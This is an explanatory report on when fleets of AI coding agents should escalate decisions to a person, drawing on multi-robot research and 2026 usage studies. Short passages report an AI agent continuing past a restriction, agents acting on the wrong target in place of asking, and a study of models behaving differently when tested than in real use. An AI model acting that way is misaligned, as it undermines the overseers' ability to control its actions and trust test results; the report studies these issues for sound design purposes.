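# When fleets of AI agents should ask a person: lessons from multi-robot teams

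## What it means for an agent to ask a person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. It edits a file or runs a command, reads the result, and chooses again. Nobody approves most of these steps. But some decisions depend on a preference the user never stated, or could do damage the user would want to prevent. In those cases, the agent can stop and escalate. *Escalation* means passing a decision, or a question about it, to a person or another decision-maker. An *escalation policy* is the set of rules for when an agent escalates, to whom, and what happens if no answer comes.

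Researchers have studied such policies for robots and uncrewed aircraft since about 2000. People who run many language-model agents now face the same problem, mostly as permission prompts and questions about what the user meant.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give an example from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. One agent is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused and are waiting for the same person to answer. Suppose this person is a developer at an online shop who has twenty such agents at work. The twenty form an *agent fleet*, a group of language-model agents working at once under one person or a small group. The developer is their *operator*, the person who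 answers requests from several robots or software agents.

The time zone and the discount call for a *clarification question*, in which the agent asks for missing information, then decides and acts itself. Another agent, which tidies the customer database, has written a script to delete four years of inactive accounts. It makes a *permission request* when it asks for a yes or a no before running the script. An agent that has failed six times to fix a payment bug makes a *full handover* when it gives the whole task back to the developer. These forms can be hard to tell apart. "Shall I use London time?" is worded as a permission request, but the agent needs a missing fact.

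Zhu and Cai (2026) list the same three forms in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents. They write that whoever delegates a task may remain available for "clarification, approval, or takeover". Groth (2026), who develops Mac apps with many agents, describes nearly the same division from practice in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*. For a while, each agent's conversation had a coloured dot in its title: green for a code change ready for a decision, yellow for an agent that needed input, and red for one that was stuck.

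Each form of request requires different work from the developer. The developer can answer yes or no in a second, but a good answer may take half an hour. Clarifying requires a settled view of what the shop wants but no study of the agent's work, and a careless answer affects everything the agent builds afterwards. A handover takes the most effort, because the developer must first work out what the agent has already tried. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. With the payment bug, for example, the developer can take over the task at any moment and still have no idea what is wrong with the code.

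### What the older research set out to solve

A machine that never asks a person will get some decisions wrong that the person would have got right, but if it asks about everything, it is little better than a remote-controlled machine. *Adjustable autonomy* is a design in which a machine changes, during operation, how much it decides alone. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe wrote that the fundamental question in the field is arguably whether and when to transfer control, and they found two faults in the existing answers.

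Scerri and colleagues proposed a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that passes a decision between people and agents, or gives them more time, until one of them decides. They tried it in Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group. Earlier methods made a single, rigid transfer and ignored its effect on the rest of the team. If the person was in a meeting, the agent waited, and so did every teammate whose plans depended on the decision. With such a strategy, the checkout agent in the developer's fleet might ask the developer the discount question, tell the agents that depend on the answer to do something else first, try a colleague after an hour, and, if no one answers, choose whichever rule is easier to change later.

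Teams of aircraft made the problem harder because operators became scarce. Suppose 24 uncrewed aircraft each need a two-minute decision every half hour. Those decisions would take 96 minutes of operator time per hour, which is too much for one operator and would keep two busy 80% of the time. Requests also arrive unevenly, because aircraft searching the same valley reach the same bad weather together. Researchers later simulated teams of 80 vehicles. Even with one machine and one person, the machine's doubt has to justify an interruption. With dozens of machines, it also has to matter more than whatever else the operator could be attending to.

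### How people run agents in late 2026

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how many agents people run at once. They come from usage data for Codex, whose weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as running in parallel when their activity in separate conversations overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and took each user's peak over a week in June. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once that week (67.4% of those on organizational accounts and 63.9% of those on individual ones), and most of the rest peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one agent at a time, and about 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week.

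Running time is just as uneven. The median OpenAI employee had agents active for 2.5 hours on the day measured, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day. Spread over an eight-hour day, 71 hours would mean nearly nine agents at once. A developer with twenty agents is therefore an extreme case by mid-2026 standards. The case is perhaps less extreme than it looks, because the figures count only active agents and so exclude those that have ended their turn with a question, which matter most here.

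The jobs are also getting longer. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of individual users in December 2025 gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. Longer tasks leave more room for decisions that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. The discount rule is awkward because it is a decision about what to do that comes up while the agent is working out how to do it. Some agents no longer work in sessions that a person opens and closes. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when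 to act. Such an agent may well need to ask a question outside working hours.

The effect of this on the people in charge is clearest at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. The title comes from one employee's description of the job.

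It is easy to read too much into the 80%, because waiting for input presumably includes agents that have finished their work and have no new instructions, and an idle agent may cost almost nothing. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The figures on reading are harder to dismiss. In engineering and research, a person would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, and a week has 168 hours. These engineers therefore approve most of the work without having read everything behind it.

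Hochstein also highlights one engineer's complaint that the agents are like children. One child has a cut finger, and another announces just as urgently, "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency". The engineer cannot tell from the tone which request matters. Some employees have built an agent solely to triage other agents' requests. The share of interactive sessions that go to managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%.

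OpenAI and Anthropic sell these agents, and their staff use them under unusually easy conditions. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. Both studies are better evidence of what happens to heavy users than of how common such users are.

### From doubt to answer

A request begins when something marks a decision as doubtful. This may be the model's reasoning, or a fixed rule in the surrounding software that catches every command containing "delete". If nothing does, the agent doesn't ask. The checkout agent might assume that discounts should be added together and write the code that way, and the developer would learn of the decision from a customer.

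Once the agent notices the doubt, it has to decide whether to ask. Wang and colleagues give it two alternatives, which are to search existing records for the answer or to carry on with the parts of the task that do not depend on it. The shop's old test files may well contain the discount rule. If the agent does ask, its request joins a queue with those of the other nineteen agents until the developer answers, or until the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question. The loss that builds up while a decision is pending is called the *wait cost*. It includes delay to other agents, such as the one that writes the invoice template, which also needs the discount rule.

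The developer, another person or an *automated reviewer* then answers the request. An automated reviewer is a separate model or rule set that allows or blocks an agent's actions in a person's place, as in Claude Code's auto mode. If the developer answers, the value of the answer depends on how carefully they review the request. People review requests less carefully as the requests pile up, which is called *approval fatigue*. The script that deletes four years of accounts looks much the same on screen as the thirty harmless commands before it.

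The *default on timeout* is what the system does when a request has gone unanswered for a set time. It might go ahead with the action, drop it, or try another person, which sends the request back into a queue. If the designers never chose a default, the agent waits until somebody happens to look, and that becomes the default.

### Where robots and software agents part ways

A finding about aircraft teams applies to software agents only if the conditions behind it also hold for those agents. Four of these conditions differ enough between the two settings that we can use them to test whether a finding applies.

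The most obvious difference is how much harm a delay does. An aircraft burns fuel or battery while it waits for its operator, even if it can hover, and the thing it was following may be gone in a minute. A coding agent can stop overnight and resume with its files intact, so a rule designed to spare an aircraft a ten-second delay may be pointless for the sales report. Waiting can still cause problems, because other agents may depend on the answer, and if the shop's website is down, even a few minutes matter. When the code is shared, nineteen other agents also go on changing it, and by morning the question may concern a file that no longer exists.

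It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. Programmers keep their work under version control, which stores earlier states of every file, so they can easily reverse a bad edit once they notice it. They can't restore a crashed aircraft this way. Agents also increasingly act outside the files, and no one can unsend an email to every customer or recover accounts deleted without a backup. Zhu and Cai accordingly separate reversible actions under approval from actions that change the outside world directly. The same agent may do both within a minute, so the test applies to each action rather than to the agent as a whole.

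The aircraft research mostly assumes a trained operator, on shift at a console, whose job is to answer questions. A developer supervising agents is less available, because they have meetings and go home. Wang and colleagues model such a person as available in any given period with some fixed probability. If that probability is one in ten, a question waits ten periods on average before the person turns up, and longer if other questions go first. The larger difference is training. By OpenAI's count, the number of Codex users who are not developers grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold on organizational accounts between August 2025 and early June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) puts knowledge workers at about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users, or roughly a million people. An accountant among them can click "yes" on a request to run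 a system command, but may have no way to judge it. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that even some power users feel mentally fried from supervising several streams of agent work.

Finally, many agents may make the same mistake at once. Aircraft share software too, but each sees different ground through its own sensors, so at least part of their error is independent. The developer's twenty agents may all run on one model with the same instructions. Suppose each has a 5% chance of misreading some instruction. If the errors are independent, about one of the twenty agents goes wrong, and its work will clash with that of the others, which gives the developer a chance to notice. If the errors are perfectly shared, there is a 5% chance that all twenty go wrong together, and no difference between their results will reveal the mistake. Zhu and Cai list correlated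 failure among the costs of organizing agents into groups. When all the agents share a doubt, the developer can receive twenty copies of one question within a minute. But if they share a false assumption, they can all file the day's sales under the wrong date without any of them asking a question.

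## How an agent notices a decision that needs a person

A supervisor can often spot trouble by watching one machine, but can't watch 80 aircraft that way or read everything 20 coding agents write. The machines in a large team therefore have to pick out the decisions that need a person's attention. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) describes how a team of uncrewed aircraft might do this when no aircraft knows what the whole team is doing.

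### Signs of trouble in a team

Coordinating a team involves many small chores, such as finding an aircraft for each task. If one large protocol handles them all, nothing tracks how any single chore is going. Scerri and colleagues made each chore a separate role, so that the software could reason about it and identify when a person's input might help.

One method treats three things as signs of possible trouble: a task that nobody takes, a team member without a task, and a plan that overruns. A team member can detect any of these from local information. For example, an aircraft trying to hand a search task to a teammate can count the refusals even if it knows nothing else about its team. A small program, with a fallback action for each sign, then carries the decision around the team until it gets a person's input or decides by itself.

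None of these signs proves that anything is wrong. An idle aircraft may be a sensible reserve, and a plan may be late only because of a headwind. The aircraft that raises the flag can't tell, because the information it would need is elsewhere in the team. Aircraft should therefore flag liberally, since a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but a real problem that no aircraft flags never reaches anyone who might recognize it.

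Scerri and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 80 vehicles and two simulated decision-makers, and they describe the results as initial. Such a test can show that the system runs with dozens of vehicles sending flags to two decision-makers, but not whether the flags were worth a person's time. Unlike a person, a simulated commander doesn't get bored, and it has only the information about the mission that its programmers included.

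The same signs exist in a fleet of software agents, and they are easy to monitor. A plan is overrunning when an agent has failed six times to fix the payment bug. A task is going untaken when it sits in a shared queue all morning. But all three signs appear only when work has stalled. A checkout agent that wrongly adds two discounts together still finishes on time and takes its next task, so it shows none of them. To catch that kind of error, something has to examine the decision itself.

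### Rules that go by the type of action

The simplest check on a single decision is a fixed rule that makes the agent stop before certain types of action. The broadest such rule applies to every action. For example, Claude Code by default requires its user to approve each action by hand, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

The same study suggests that requiring a person to approve every action would be wasteful. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of outside software by an agent) from customers who build on its models, and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would get about 125 requests for each irreversible action. A narrower rule might cover only deletions, payments and outgoing mail.

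The big advantage of a fixed rule is that the model doesn't have to notice anything. The script that deletes four years of accounts triggers the rule even if the model is certain that nobody wants those accounts. But a rule about types of action doesn't take into account what an action means, so the code that adds the two discounts together counts as just another file edit.

Some developers have also tried to write fixed rules for unclear requests. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for Codex users, includes a short script that runs before the agent uses a tool. It searches the project for classes, the named building blocks of a program, whose names contain words like "service" or "handler". If it finds more than three matches for one word, it stops with a warning that the word is ambiguous. However, the script never checks whether the task mentions that word,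 so in a project with four handler classes, it would stop with the same warning even if the task were to change the colour of a button.

### The model's own doubt

The alternative is to let the model judge when it needs help. Anthropic has the largest body of data on what happens then. It had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code by the reason the agent stopped, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's stop. These were the most common reasons:

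| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

About one stop in nine was a permission request. This presumably excludes approvals that the default settings require, since the model doesn't choose them. In most of the other cases, the agent lacked something the user had, such as a preference, a password or the output of a test. A company that builds only a yes-or-no prompt for its agents has provided for the least common of the five reasons for stopping.

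Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. It also notes that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before it writes code, may affect the figures. Another possible explanation is that complex tasks contain more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random moments would ask more often on them. The figures can't rule this out because they measure questions per task, not per decision.

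A designer can ask the model to rate its doubt as a number. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates from 0 to 1 how unclear the request is, and must ask a question when the rating passes a threshold. It rates its confidence in its next action separately. The researchers tested the method on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of them. A request for a black leather item might lose both adjectives, and an instruction about where to put a mug became "put a mug somewhere".

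The two ratings are worth keeping separate because they call for different responses. An agent that lacks a fact may be able to look it up, but only the user can say what an ambiguous request meant. A single confidence score would be low in both cases, so the agent couldn't use it to tell them apart.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent busy writing code may struggle to notice what its instructions left out. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had a main agent explore the project and edit the code while a separate "intent agent" read the history of the work and looked for missing information. They tested the pair on a version of SWE-bench Verified (a set of 500 real software problems) with crucial details missing from the problem descriptions.

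With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, an agent that could not ask questions solved 54.80% of the tasks. A single agent told at every turn to check for gaps and ask about them solved 61.20%. Splitting the two jobs between the pair raised that to 69.40%, a gain of about eight points. The pair came close to the 70.40% solved by an agent told outright that the description was incomplete and that it had to ask first, and to the 70.80% solved by an agent with the full description.

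According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, the pair asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks (68.8%), with an average of 3.06 questions on each of those. On the other 156 tasks, the pair solved 120 and the agent that could not ask solved 121. On the 344 tasks where the pair did ask, it solved 66%, while these figures imply that the agent that could not ask solved only about 44%. So the intent agent was unsure mainly on the tasks where the missing details mattered.

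This ability varies by model. With Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the pair reached the same 69.40%, but it asked on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.71 questions. That many questions would make it a much worse system for a developer with twenty agents, despite the identical score. The single Claude agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, after it had already built on its guesses, while the pair asked 85.2% of its questions in the early and middle stages.

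Every description in this test was missing something, so the results don't show how often the pair would interrupt a user whose request was already clear. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with four other models on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete task came with a list of the questions an agent needed to ask. On average, 33% of the method's questions matched a needed one, and it asked only 24% of the needed questions. When GPT-5.5 worked without a second agent, 59% of its questions were needed, but it asked only 15% of the needed questions.

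These figures look far worse than Edwards and Schuster's, partly because they measure something else. An agent can solve a task without asking every listed question, and a sensible question that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm. Fang and colleagues also ran the models at low reasoning effort. Still, GPT-5.5 tended to flag sparingly.

Fang and colleagues' own method tests whether the answer to a question would make any difference. For the discount question, it would write three programs that add the coupon to the loyalty discount and three that allow only one of them, then run all six on the same set of at least seven shopping baskets. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree, which guards against a bug in one program. The question passes if the two groups produce different totals for even one basket. Further checks drop questions that the request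 or an earlier answer has already settled. With this method, 45% of the questions the agents asked were needed, and they asked 38% of the needed questions, which was the best result in the comparison.

An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the same request instead of candidate questions, and asks a question when the programs behave differently. Only 17% of its questions were needed, because programs also behave differently when one of them has a bug. Like any fleet that runs on one model, the method also misses a false assumption that the model makes every time, because the programs then behave the same way and it asks nothing.

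### What a confidence score is worth

How well a threshold on stated doubt works depends on how accurate the agent's confidence scores are. A confidence score is *calibrated* if, among all decisions given a score of *p*, a fraction *p* are right. In symbols, Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*, where *c* is the score and *Y* is 1 when the decision is right. For example, if an agent's scores are calibrated, about 180 of every 200 decisions it scores at 0.9 should be right.

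*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Suppose 1% of an agent's decisions need a person, and the agent puts the chance at 1% every time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help identify those decisions. A useful score also has to be higher for decisions that need a person than for those that don't.

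A survey by Lin and colleagues found mixed evidence that language models manage even the first part. Large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompting. But training on human feedback, which most commercial models undergo, can make their stated confidence less reliable and push it too high. In the survey's own experiments, four models worked on tasks of up to 50 steps, and their stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the run, when the most work depended on the agent's earlier assumptions.

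Confidence scores for single steps are also hard to combine into a score for the whole task. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and correctly reports 50% for both. Multiplying the scores gives a 25% chance that the whole task succeeds. But if both steps succeed only when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one step needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. The checkout task is more like the case where both steps need heads, since one wrong discount rule spoils everything built on it. Multiplying would therefore give too low a score, and the agent would ask too often. Overconfidence at each step has the opposite effect, and in the survey's experiment with short chains of questions, that effect was larger.

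A fixed threshold such as 0.7 is therefore rather arbitrary. The same score may mean something different at step 3 than at step 40, or after the developer switches models. A team that wants to use such scores would have to check them against its own agents' record, separately for early and late steps.

### Why most requests can be false alarms

Even a good detector sends mostly false alarms if few decisions need a person. As an invented example, suppose the developer's fleet makes 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, and 1% of them, or ten, need the developer. The detector catches nine of those ten (90%) but also wrongly flags 99 of the other 990 (10%). The developer therefore gets 108 requests, about one every four and a half minutes, and 99 of them are false alarms.

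The next table applies the same detector to 1,000 decisions while varying the share that need a person.

| Share of decisions that need a person | Requests sent | Requests that matter | Needed requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 9 (8%) | 1 |
| 25% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 25 |
| 50% | 500 | 450 (90%) | 50 |

The bottom row corresponds to the shopping and household tests, where half the tasks lacked details. A detector that does very well on those tests could still interrupt people too often in a real fleet.

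Those tests count tasks, while the example counts decisions. If one task in four contains a single doubtful decision, and each task involves 25 decisions, only 1% of decisions are doubtful. An agent that checks for gaps once, when it receives a task, will therefore raise far fewer false alarms than one that checks at every step, but it can't notice a gap that only shows up partway through the work.

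The developer could also make the detector stricter. Suppose it now catches six of the ten decisions that matter and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, or about ten. The developer gets 16 requests instead of 108, but the detector misses four decisions that matter instead of one. The stricter setting avoids 89 false alarms but adds three misses, so the liberal setting is better only if a miss is worse than about thirty needless interruptions.

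A miss surely does that much harm when the script deletes the accounts. A miss about the time zone in the sales report probably doesn't, because the developer can correct it the next morning. The case for flagging liberally therefore carries over from aircraft to software agents for actions that nobody can undo, but it is much weaker for other actions. Even this comparison overstates the case for flagging liberally, because it ignores approval fatigue.

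### Requests that never arrive

The damage from a missed request depends partly on whether the agent can find the answer elsewhere. ClarEval, a benchmark by Li, Wu and Chang, uses short programming exercises with a missing goal, a missing premise or an ambiguous term. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that in the benchmark's baseline test, 8.94% of solutions to the unclear exercises were correct, compared with 89.02% once someone had clarified the instructions. The silent agent in Edwards and Schuster's test still solved more than half of its tasks, probably because it had a whole project to read, and the existing code often contained what the description left out. The shop's discount rule may be in an old test file, but the developer's wish to keep the inactive accounts is probably not written down anywhere.

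*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, on 69 groups of tasks in running servers and deploying software, all based on real incidents. The tasks in each group had the same environment and safe action, but varied in how clearly the instruction stated the intent, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. When the target was unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one instead of asking. Cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect on what they did.

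There is a strong argument for using fixed rules alongside the model's uncertainty to decide when to ask a person. The model may well detect that "the old database" could refer to two databases, but it can't be relied on to be more cautious because one of them holds customer accounts. A rule that stops every deletion until a person approves it covers this case without needing the model to assess the risk.

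Agents don't always stop, even at a clear barrier. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude continued past a restriction, though the real-world impact was minimal.

It is hard to say how common such misses are, because tests may give the wrong rate. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised or lowered success rates a good deal, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Miss rates from tests may therefore be too high for everyday work, though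 the gap may differ in size or direction outside this one company's tests.

Records of real use provide a little evidence of agents failing to ask for help when they should have. Anthropic reports that when people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of those interruptions must have answered questions the agent should have asked. But they include only the misses that a person caught while the agent was working.

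The developer will hear about every false alarm, since each one arrives as a request, but will have to search for the misses. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the detector leaves 892 unflagged, and one of these needed a person. If the developer checked 100 of them at random, the chance of finding it would be about 11%.

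## Whether to ask, look for the answer, or carry on

After an agent flags a doubtful decision, it must decide whether the question is worth a person's time. Researchers had a rule for this long before language-model agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Based on this estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in the appointment itself.

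The rule is to pick whichever of these has the highest expected value for the user. To apply it, a designer assigns a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wanted. The values in this table are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, creating it is worth *p* on average, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1*p*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*p*. The program should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.29 and create the appointment when *p* is above 0.89. In between, it should ask, because the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the disruption.

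These thresholds depend on how disruptive an interruption is and how harmful a mistake would be. If the user is busy and each interruption lowers the score by a further 0.2, the range in which the program should ask shrinks to between 0.57 and 0.67. A more harmful mistake widens the range. If an unwanted action scores −20 instead of 0, as it might for the script that deletes four years of accounts, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure. A fixed confidence threshold such as 0.7 doesn't adjust for either change.

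LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing a day. The checkout agent could similarly keep the discount rule in a single setting, so that a wrong guess takes a minute to correct.

### Why doubt alone is not a reason to ask

Agents that ask whenever their confidence is lowest can end up asking the less useful question. They would ask about the payment bug, because the agent that has failed six times to fix it is very unsure of its next attempt. But the developer hasn't looked at that code for months and may have no better idea, so asking would gain almost nothing. The checkout agent might be 80% sure of the discount rule, which the developer knows by heart, so asking about the rule would raise the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points.

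In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty in terms of the value of support, which is the probability that help would materially improve what the agent would have produced alone. It therefore depends on the helper as well as the agent. They then look for the policy that asks least often while ensuring that the agent acts alone in less than a chosen share of the cases where help would have improved the result. The best policy is to ask when the value of support is above a threshold. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about long tasks, where the likelihood of failure matters less than whether stepping in now would change the outcome.

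Nobody learns whether help would have improved a result unless the agent asks for it. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have the agent ask at random in a small share of the cases that fall below the threshold, and use the answers to adjust the threshold. They tested this method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household plans and mathematics problems. The model asked for help much less often with the method than when it decided for itself, and it missed about as many cases where help would have been useful, or fewer.

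A small fleet would learn slowly from random questions. In the earlier example, the detector left 892 decisions a day unflagged, and one of them needed the developer. Asking the developer about a random 1% of these would add about nine requests a day and catch a missed decision about once in a hundred days.

### Putting a price on the user's effort

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted the decision rule to language models. The agent compares the expected value of its best action after an answer with the value of its best action now, then subtracts the cost of the question:

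net value = (expected value after the answer) − (value of acting now) − (cost of asking)

Suppose the checkout agent is 70% sure that the shop allows only one discount, and it earns 10 points for using the correct rule and none for using a wrong one. It would earn 7 points on average by acting now and 10 by acting on the developer's answer, so the answer is worth 3 points. If the sales agent is also 70% sure of its time zone, but earns only 1 point for a correct choice, the answer is worth 0.3 points. If each question subtracts 0.5 points, only the checkout agent should ask, although both agents are equally confident.

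In Dong and colleagues' version, the language model supplies most of the numbers. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean, proposes a few questions, generates possible answers to each, and estimates how those answers would change the probabilities. It asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

A game of twenty questions shows how the stakes affect when to stop asking. Correctly identifying an animal earned 1 point, while correctly identifying an illness from a real doctor's conversation with a patient earned 10. Each question deducted 0.05 points. In one illness example, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence settled on a wrong diagnosis after nine questions, while the value-of-information rule continued for four more questions and dropped that diagnosis. In one animal example, the value-of-information rule stopped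 after eight questions with the right animal, at 55% confidence. The confidence rule would have continued to the seventeenth question.

The method also needed fewer questions on a test of predicting which flight a user would prefer. With GPT-4.1, it asked 1.49 questions on average and scored as well as a fixed scheme that asked four. But the results got worse as the penalty for each question increased. This table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the combined guessing games.

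| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The alternative had an advantage because Dong and colleagues chose the best of several methods and settings separately for each level of penalty on questions. At the highest penalty, the best alternative was never to ask. An agent that correctly estimated the value of its questions would do at least as well on average as one that never asked, so the model probably overestimated how much information it would get from asking. This is a serious weakness for a fleet, because questions are a heavy burden on a developer with twenty agents.

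Someone also has to set the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, so the tenth interruption in an hour counts the same as the first. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and that the rule would work with a more realistic penalty.

### When the answer may be in the records

LookOut could ask, act or do nothing. A software agent can often also search for the answer, for example in the shop's old test files. An aircraft can fly round for another look, but that uses fuel and won't reveal what its commander would prefer. Wang and colleagues note that searching makes the problem different from the one studied with robots, because an agent can find the answer itself and no longer need help, even after it has asked.

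In their model, an agent lacks one fact and has some independent work, which doesn't depend on that fact. In each period, the agent can either make one search or do one unit of work. It can also send a question and continue while the question is open. The task is complete when the work is done and the agent has the fact.

Searching becomes less promising with every failure, since each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records at all. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain it, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

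q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

Wang and colleagues work through a case with *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5. The penalties are 1 for each period of delay, 0.1 for each search, and 1 for each answer, to account for the person's time. The person is available in half of all periods, so an agent that only waits will wait two periods on average. If the agent has already asked and has no other work, a successful search therefore avoids an expected penalty of 3, made up of 2 for the delay and 1 for the answer.

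| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 |

While the person is away, the agent should keep searching as long as the expected saving exceeds the 0.1 penalty for each search. After five failures, it should stop searching and wait.

A separate threshold, which depends on the penalty for interrupting the person, determines when the agent should ask. If the penalty is 1.6 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. At a penalty of 3, it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. The penalty must roughly double to justify each additional search before asking.

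An agent searches six times before asking, but one that has already asked gives up after five. This is because a successful search before asking avoids the interruption fee. Once the agent has sent the question, the fee applies whatever happens next, so a successful search saves less.

How much a question disrupts the developer depends partly on how the system delivers it. A question that appears silently in a list is far less disruptive than a pop-up in the middle of a meeting, so agents can reasonably send silent questions early.

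### Why an agent with other work may do better to ask first

It would be natural to expect an agent with other work to postpone its question, because it has something useful to do while it searches. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. In their example, the records contain the answer with probability 0.5, and a single search settles whether they do. The interruption fee is 1, and the other costs are the same as before. These are the expected total costs under their model:

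| | Search first | Ask first, keep searching | Ask first, stop searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 | 4.00 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 | 4.00 |

If an agent with no other work searches first, it incurs a penalty of 1 for the period and 0.1 for the search. Half the time the search fails, which adds 1 for the interruption, 1 for the answer and 2 for the expected wait. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.10.

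If the agent also has one unit of other work to do, asking first becomes the better choice. If it searches first and succeeds, it still has to do the work afterwards, which adds a period half the time. If it asks first and the person is available, it can work while it waits for the answer, so the work takes no extra time. The work then adds a period only if the person is away and the search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time.

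The checkout agent should therefore ask the developer about the discount and build the address form while it waits. If the form is already finished, the agent should check the old test files before asking.

The table also shows the benefit of letting an agent withdraw a question. If an agent with other work has to stop searching once it has asked, asking first costs 4.00 and searching first costs 3.60, so it would search first. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question when it finds the answer, asking first costs 3.55, so it would ask first. In this case, allowing withdrawals raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, because the agent now asks before it has searched. However, the task finishes 0.75 periods sooner on average, which outweighs the extra interruptions and answers.

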